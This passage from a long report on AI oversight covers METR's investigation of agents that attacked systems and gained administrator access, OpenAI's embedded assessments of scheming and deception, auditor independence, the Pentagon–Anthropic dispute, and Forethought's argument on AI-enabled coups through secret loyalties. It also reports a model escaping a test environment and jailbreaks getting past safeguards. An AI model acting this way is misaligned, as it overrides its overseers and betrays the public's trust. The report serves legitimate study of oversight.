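Some of the evidence came from systems that the agents had attacked. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, at least a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it. METR found no sign that the agents had altered the board significantly but could not rule it out. METR had so much material to review that it had to delegate much of the reading to its own AI agents. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that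 had taken part in the attack.

The largest gaps came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later compromise of its own systems. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and METR agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how OpenAI had responded. METR therefore could not judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, or find out whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee. California's investigators, who had subpoenas, later learned of dozens of losses of control that OpenAI had not disclosed.

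OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. The public could therefore trust that the report did not omit a major finding within its scope.

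METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing. But it admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Any assessor that needs a developer's invitation faces the same pressure, however it is funded.

One commenter on a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets. This American agency investigates plane crashes under its own legal authority, so airlines cannot choose its questions or edit its findings. The agency cannot order airlines to change their practices, but it publishes recommendations that regulators must respond to.

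### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will examine:

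| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of the models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Successive versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
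| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from earlier training and test runs |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months on the pilot. They will examine models during training and internal use, which tests of a finished model cannot do. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI also plans to have METR test the company's monitoring systems. These arrangements are large improvements on testing a model just before its release.

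But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI tightly controls assessors' conversations with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,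 that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This attestation rule guards against publishing an engineer's mistake or a rumour the engineer has repeated. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an awkward fact that Apollo has no other way to prove. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

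Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce controls the content of its report and will list which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. It will also study at least one of the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about, but it cannot publish results about them.

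Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and, after them, the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and will give it the complete, unredacted findings. This direct access is one of the pilot's best features, because the committee can stop a release and will hear about problems from someone other than management.

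OpenAI's rules also require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. They provide for cooling-off periods, which can stop people from moving too quickly between an assessor and the company it assesses. They also provide for responsible disclosure periods, which give a developer time to fix a weakness before the assessor publishes it. This delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end, because without one a developer could hold back a report by fixing the weakness slowly.

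Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily invited four credible organisations, but thinks the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. The reports will show whether the assessors could find and publish anything that embarrassed OpenAI.

### Who pays the assessors

The four organisations depend on different sources of money. METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. Transluce is a nonprofit and isn't taking payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Apollo Research received early grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Apollo reported in its *18 Month Update* (2024) that it was still looking for long-term donors and that its leaders were spending a lot of time raising money. It now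 also offers Watcher, a product for monitoring AI systems, which could create a conflict of interest if Apollo assessed a customer.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire therefore has links to both companies. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence.

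OpenAI has compensated some earlier assessors with money or subsidised computing. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI has said that this compensation never depends on favourable results. That rule prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor could still worry about whether the company will invite it back.

An experiment in India shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) compared these auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. In the second year, they also paid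 these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, it is hard to know how much each one helped.

### Lessons from financial audits

Listed companies also pay their own auditors. The arrangement failed at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than management, now hire the auditor. The partner in charge must change every five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial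 job at the client.

Congress also created a public body to inspect auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose some audits because they are risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The finding still suggests that auditors need supervision even under strict rules.

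AI assessors have no comparable supervisor. Transluce plans to disclose its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, but this is voluntary. AI assessors also have much less leverage than auditors, because a developer can release a model without an assessor's approval. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion on its accounts every year, so an auditor who refuses to sign can cause a crisis.

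Recent proposals borrow from financial auditing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which assessors then try to verify or disprove, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. This makes the results easy to interpret, but a developer could leave out claims it expected to fail. In financial reporting, accounting standards largely prevent such omissions by specifying what a company must report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if a developer is trying to deceive the auditors.

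The Gujarat experiment suggests that both proposals could also have developers pay into a common fund and have an independent body choose each company's assessor. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

### Cost, leaks and false assurance

The main costs are skilled staff and computing. Suppose a developer hosted 50 assessors all year at $500,000 each, and they used computing as quickly as METR did during its six days at OpenAI. The total would be

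50 × $500,000 + 250 working days × ($400,000 ÷ 6) ≈ $42 million.

This is about 0.06% of the $70.7 billion in commitments that fell due for Anthropic in the year after September 2026. The leading developers can easily afford it, but a small company could not. The shortage of people with the necessary skills is a harder problem, and many of those people already work for the developers. METR acknowledged that assessments also take up the time of the engineers who are dealing with an emergency.

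Leaks are a more serious concern, because an assessor could reveal how to defeat a safeguard or give a competitor valuable information. Having assessors work on the developer's premises and devices reduces this risk. Deep access can also improve security. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic allowed a METR employee, David Rein, to spend three weeks attacking some of its systems for monitoring its internal agents, and how he found several new weaknesses.

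Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI reported that its models gained internet access because of a mistake in a test environment at Irregular, a security company. One of the models broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. Assessors who handle dangerous models therefore need security standards at least as strict as the developer's.

It is harder to answer the objection that a favourable report could reassure people too much. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious hidden problem, and an assessment detects such a problem 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the developer has a problem is

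(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

The report has reduced the risk from 30% to 20%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If the assessment detected 90% of problems, the risk would fall to about 4%. The value of a clean report therefore depends heavily on the assessor's access. Assessors can limit the danger of false reassurance by stating prominently what they did not examine, as METR did. But a developer's marketing department is unlikely to repeat those caveats, and many readers will remember only that outsiders checked the company.

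### Examining plans, boards and owners

Assessors study models and safeguards far more often than they study the people in charge. OpenAI's four embedded assessments all concern how models behave or how OpenAI tests and monitors them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* looked at whole companies rather than single models, but focused on capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress. An assessor could do this work well without learning who owned the company or what its chief executive planned to do with a more powerful model.

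Ownership would be the easiest of these subjects to check. A forensic accountant would need the full share register, including non-voting stock, and every private agreement that gives an investor special rights. The accountant could then confirm holdings directly with the investors, as financial auditors do with banks, and require the managers of special-purpose vehicles to name the people investing through them. The developer could make cooperation a condition of investing.

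To examine board decisions, an assessor would need the minutes, the papers directors received and interviews with the directors. An obvious test would be to compare what OpenAI's staff knew about the Hugging Face attack between 27 June and 21 July with what they told the Safety and Security Committee. This would probably take a few days and reveal no training secrets. But the committee could not be the only body to receive the findings, because the assessor would also be examining its conduct.

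Plans are harder to verify because people can change their minds, but budgets, hiring targets and allocations of computing power show what a company is preparing to do. An assessor with these records could have established whether OpenAI's superalignment team received the computing power it was promised. The assessor could now check when Anthropic starts the training run it says it has delayed. The assessor could also compare the plans a company shows its board and investors with the ones it describes in public, and report any contradiction without publishing the plans.

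Some promises need this kind of check before they come due. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI still stands by this promise and how it would carry it out. An assessor could find out whether the company has decided who would judge whether a project qualifies, and on what evidence. If nobody at OpenAI has ever discussed this, there is little reason to rely on the promise.

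Developers could hire law firms for such work, but a law firm's duty is to its client. After WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's dismissal, OpenAI released only its own summary of the findings. An assessor chosen by a regulator or state attorney general, with the right to publish its findings, would be more credible. But executives could still keep their real intentions out of company records. An invited assessor would probably never have seen Greg Brockman's private journal, for example.

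## How open are governments about their own role?

A government can be an AI developer's customer, regulator and part-owner at the same time, and may be able to order the developer to do things against its wishes. The public can usually find out that such a relationship exists, but its terms are much harder to learn. In the United States, some of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit, as it did with OpenAI's early plans.

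### Military and intelligence contracts

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The announcements did not show how much each company would actually receive. A federal website lists the supplier and amount for most government contracts, but leaves out classified ones.

The website may also name a company other than the one that built the model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. Someone who searched only for payments to Anthropic could miss money that reached it through a contractor.

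Civilian agencies are more open. They publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 in 2024. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the public knows least about the uses that could do the most harm. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to adopt commercial models faster, according to Asianet Newsable.

Anthropic's contract terms became public largely because it sued. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans. It could not read the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had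 it. So even if Anthropic had been completely open, it could not have told the public whether the Pentagon was obeying the contract.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

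Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later declared that its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, he had a serious practical objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval.

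There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Donald Trump's policies, said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic was worried about. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman's statement from February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The denial would have been more convincing if the Pentagon had been willing to put it in the contract, because a spokesman's statement does not bind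 anyone. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. Still, its refusal to put the denial in the contract doesn't prove that it secretly planned either use, since officials may have wanted to avoid a precedent that let other suppliers set conditions.

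On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

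Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Anthropic did not see the memo until it sued.

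Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are secret ways into a system. He also complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, he told Dario Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

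The government does poorly on the test applied earlier to OpenAI's founders, because the private record does not match the public accusation. Michael would probably not have been about to sign a contract with Anthropic if he thought the company was likely to sabotage American forces, though he might have believed that a signed contract would remove the risk. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two bans were in force.

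### What the courts have decided

The courts disagree, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. Anthropic challenged the one made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and the other in a federal court in California.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | California | Temporarily blocked the government's actions |
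| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
| 27 August | California | Found the government's actions illegal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misapplied the law on supply-chain risks. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

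That lack of trust was enough for the D.C. Circuit to let the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. This is a stronger argument than Michael's claim about interference during operations, because Anthropic decides how to train each new version. However, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before the military uses it, and Judge Lin noted that the government did not explain in its record why such tests would miss this kind of manipulation.

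Some of the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who questioned the power of Anthropic's trustees, also disagrees with the majority, and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and that Congress had other threats in mind.

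The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced whether it would do so by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

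Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If other developers believe this, they have a reason to accept military terms quietly, which would leave the public knowing even less. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, published only some of the contract's wording.

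### Does Washington own part of any developer?

The American government does not appear to own shares in any frontier AI developer, but it has openly considered buying or accepting them. The best official evidence comes from President Trump, who said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He also confirmed that he was discussing a stake with OpenAI, which he said "could be a beautiful thing".

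The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of its equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company first approached the White House more than a year earlier, so the public heard nothing official for about a year. Sam Altman had discussed the plan with Trump, the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary, according to GMA Network.

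Under the proposal, other leading developers would also give 5% to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the others had agreed, that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* still described the stake as potential on 13 July, and no completed deal seems to have followed.

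A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Owning it would give the government a conflict of interest, because if officials delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Washington has already delayed a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Tom's Hardware notes that news of the offer came days later. Anthropic has suggested taxing AI companies instead to pay for a "digital dividend", which would also give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth, but not in the success of one company.

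The size of a government's stake in an AI developer would reveal little about the government's power over it. When the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to have no seat on the board and, with some exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. That year it also received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which has almost no financial value but lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Intel had to publish its terms because it is a listed company, but OpenAI is private and might not have to. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns stakes and sees the stakes as bids for control, with no plan to sell them. Any agreement with an AI developer should therefore be published in full, including rights to information, vetoes and any promise about regulation.

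### What the public testing bodies publish

The American government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain does so through the AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both, but they depend on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so they face some of the same pressures as METR and Apollo Research.

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. It announced the agreements and their general purpose but not the full terms. Later that year, it and the British institute published joint reports on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The Claude report was awkward for Anthropic because the American testers found that, in most cases, publicly known tricks got past the safeguards they examined.

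In 2025, CAISI published detailed evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anyone could download these models, so CAISI did not need their developers' permission to test them or publish the results. It found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. This may well be correct, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad and so had a reason to publicise the result. Readers could trust CAISI's choice of subjects more if it published equally detailed criticism of American models.

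Britain has published its general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are not legally binding and don't include the detailed terms for testing. Its AI Security Institute reports some results by model and combines others. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly described trends without saying which models produced which results. The institute also publishes some of its testing software, so outsiders can repeat part of its work on models they can access.

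Testers have good reason to keep some findings confidential, such as instructions for making a weapon, an unfixed weakness or a developer's training methods. But if Britain's institute publishes nothing about a new model, it may have found nothing alarming, found something too dangerous to describe, or never received access. As with developers' own tests, the institute's silence would be easier to interpret if it published a list of what it had tested and any access it had been refused.

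### Who owns the Chinese developers?

Unlike Delaware's, China's company register names the shareholders of many private companies. Records from 2024 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of the company, mostly through other companies. He also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek. Later investment could have changed his share.

Moonshot's best-documented outside investor is Alibaba, which reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company for roughly $800 million. Later funding rounds have probably reduced this share. The public learned the figure because Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and has to explain large investments to its shareholders. Alibaba's filings also show that a group of its senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate most of Alibaba's directors. This resembles Anthropic's trust, except that the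 Partnership's members are insiders.

The Chinese state also invests in AI directly. A national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) began in January 2025, and that March, funds tied to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan in Z.ai. Z.ai disclosed its state shareholders in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale in January 2026.

A special management share is a small stake, typically 1%, that gives a state body a board seat or a veto. In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator acquired 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. A similar stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary came with one of three board seats. No such share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot or the part of Alibaba that builds its Qwen models.

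The register has serious limits. Suppose a city owns 60% of a fund, the fund owns 30% of a partnership, and the partnership owns 10% of a developer. The city's financial interest is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.8%.

If the fund manages the partnership, though, the city may control the whole 10%, while the developer's own entry would show only the partnership. The register doesn't show private agreements about votes, or whether someone holds shares on another person's behalf. Many Chinese technology companies have a parent in the Cayman Islands that controls the Chinese business by contract instead of owning it, so the names in the Chinese register may not be those of the people who profit. China began to collect information about beneficial owners in November 2024, but it shares this information with officials and banks, not the public.

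The state can also control a developer without owning any of it. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to help with intelligence work and keep it secret. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel abroad freely and had given up their passports. A share register would not reveal either form of pressure. A Chinese developer would also struggle to sue the government as Anthropic did, because Chinese courts do not accept administrative lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

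China publishes some useful information about the state's role. The internet regulator lists the generative AI services it has approved but doesn't publish its safety assessments of them. The military posts notices of some of its purchases online, and researchers at Georgetown University used 2,857 of these notices from 2023 and 2024 to study which organisations supplied it with AI. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about who sells to the Chinese military, though the most sensitive contracts are presumably missing.

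### How secret programmes are checked

In the United States, congressional committees, inspectors general and judges can examine classified work without publishing it. Each of these checks can fail when it depends on the agency under review for information.

Congressional committees receive secret briefings and control budgets. But the Pentagon can limit information about its most sensitive programmes to the leaders of the defence committees, who may have no staff with the clearance or expertise to help them. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth sent the committees the legally required notices. According to the California court, they did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered, although he had to decide that none was reasonably available.

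Inspectors general investigate their own departments and can read classified records. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors may now worry that they could be fired for an unwelcome report.

Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they often defer to officials on national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Journalists and the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, and an AI contract may contain both.

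Congressional oversight had one of its clearest successes in 1975, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated a secret surveillance programme called SHAMROCK. Three American telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had later taken over the programme. The Pentagon ended it in May 1975, and the committee made it public that autumn. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring court orders for much of this kind of surveillance. The investigation worked because the committee could demand records and was willing to publish over the administration's objections, but it came 30 years after the programme began.

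Oversight failed in a more troubling way after 2006, when a secret court allowed the NSA to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was untrue but could not lawfully reveal why. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

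Judges approved the phone programme and legislators knew about it, so it passed the checks that were supposed to prevent abuse. Yet for seven years the government relied on an interpretation of the law that the public could not read and that a court later rejected. The words "all lawful uses" in an AI contract may therefore be less reassuring than they seem, because such a limit is only as clear as the government's current interpretation of the law, part of which may be secret.

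### What governments could safely reveal

Governments have strong reasons to keep operational details secret. An enemy that knew which model guided American drones, and where that model made mistakes, could design attacks to exploit those mistakes. Criminals could also use public test results to find the system that was best at hacking. Even harmless facts can be revealing when combined, as when several small contracts expose a secret project.

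Governments have often exaggerated these dangers, however. American officials fought for decades to keep the total intelligence budget secret. Congress required them to publish it from 2007, and they now do so routinely, reporting about $106 billion in intelligence spending for 2024. Since 2014 the intelligence agencies have also published yearly estimates of how many foreign targets they monitor under one of their main surveillance laws, without naming the targets. Neither disclosure has caused an obvious disaster.

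Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment and prevents voters from objecting to a policy while it can still be changed. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the basic terms of AI contracts can be public even in wartime. The courts published the two bans, the Pentagon's demands and many of the negotiators' emails while American forces were using AI in the conflict with Iran. The California order does not describe any military operation in useful detail.

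The following facts concern rules, money and numbers, so governments could publish nearly all of them without revealing what a system can do or where it is used.

| What to publish | What could stay secret |
|---|---|
| Each developer that supplies a military or intelligence agency, directly or through a contractor, and the yearly total it receives | Individual projects, quantities and locations |
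| Limits on use in each contract, and how many exceptions officials have granted | The operations that needed exceptions |
| The government's legal interpretation of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Intelligence sources and targets |
| Shares, options, vetoes and board rights in developers, including offers under discussion with officials for more than 90 days | Prices still under negotiation |
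| The standard text of testing agreements, every model tested, and any refusal of access | Dangerous results and unfixed weaknesses |
| Any order or request to delay, change or release a model, within 30 days | Technical reasons that would help attackers |
| The number of serious AI failures in classified systems each year | The systems and missions involved |

Some exceptions would be necessary. A government might have to hide a supplier's name temporarily if the name alone would reveal a new weapon. An official outside the agency should approve such exceptions, and they should expire unless renewed. The public could then at least learn how many exceptions had been granted.

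## How could a rogue person or group inside be detected and stopped?

Someone inside an AI developer or government agency could misuse its models even if the organisation disclosed its plans, because that person would keep their real purpose out of official records. How hard they are to catch depends mainly on how much authority they have.

### Three kinds of rogue insider

Low-level employees who act without authority are usually the easiest insiders to stop, because managers have little reason to protect them. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its AI models and later sued him for about $1.1 million.

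An executive who uses real authority for hidden ends is harder to catch. Employees may carry out orders without knowing their purpose, or may be afraid to refuse. This happened at FTX, the bankrupt exchange that once owned part of Anthropic. One of FTX's founders testified that its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had engineers write code that let his own trading firm, Alameda, withdraw more money than it had. Bankman-Fried told the public in 2019 that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". FTX's records contained the code, and prosecutors showed it to the jury at his fraud trial. But until the company collapsed in 2022, the few people who knew about it worked for him.

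An official can also misuse a government agency, which may have legal powers that no company has and may be able to keep its orders secret. In September 1972, President Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, and they decided to do nothing with it. The plan failed because Dean needed their cooperation and they refused.

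### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader who could replace them with advanced AI would need far fewer people to cooperate. The researchers identify three risk factors.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Leaders already have legitimate authority, so they can easily justify making AI systems obey them. Davidson and his co-authors imagine an army that hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but given no clear guidance on which comes first. If the head of state gave an illegal order, some robots might follow it.

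Another risk is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition put into an AI system to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The researchers worry most about the heads of AI companies. Developers use their models to help build later ones, so a loyalty in an internal model could eventually spread to systems that an army buys. The army might test those systems carefully and still miss a problem that began years earlier inside the developer.

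The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people who controlled models far better than anyone else's at hacking, political strategy or designing weapons could seize power even if the army still relied on human soldiers. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have to use weaker models to examine the best ones.

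The argument doesn't depend on developers being able to reliably make AI do what they want. If they can, someone could make it serve a small group. If they can't, someone might still attempt a coup with AI that only appeared obedient, and might later lose power to it.

### Which premises depend on future AI

All three risk factors require AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the argument. The researchers meant systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and strategy. Open and secret loyalties are most dangerous if governments and armies also depend heavily on AI.

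Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. People still lead the rest, so its executives cannot yet do without their staff. In 2025 the researchers thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical work. That protection will weaken as AI does more of the work.

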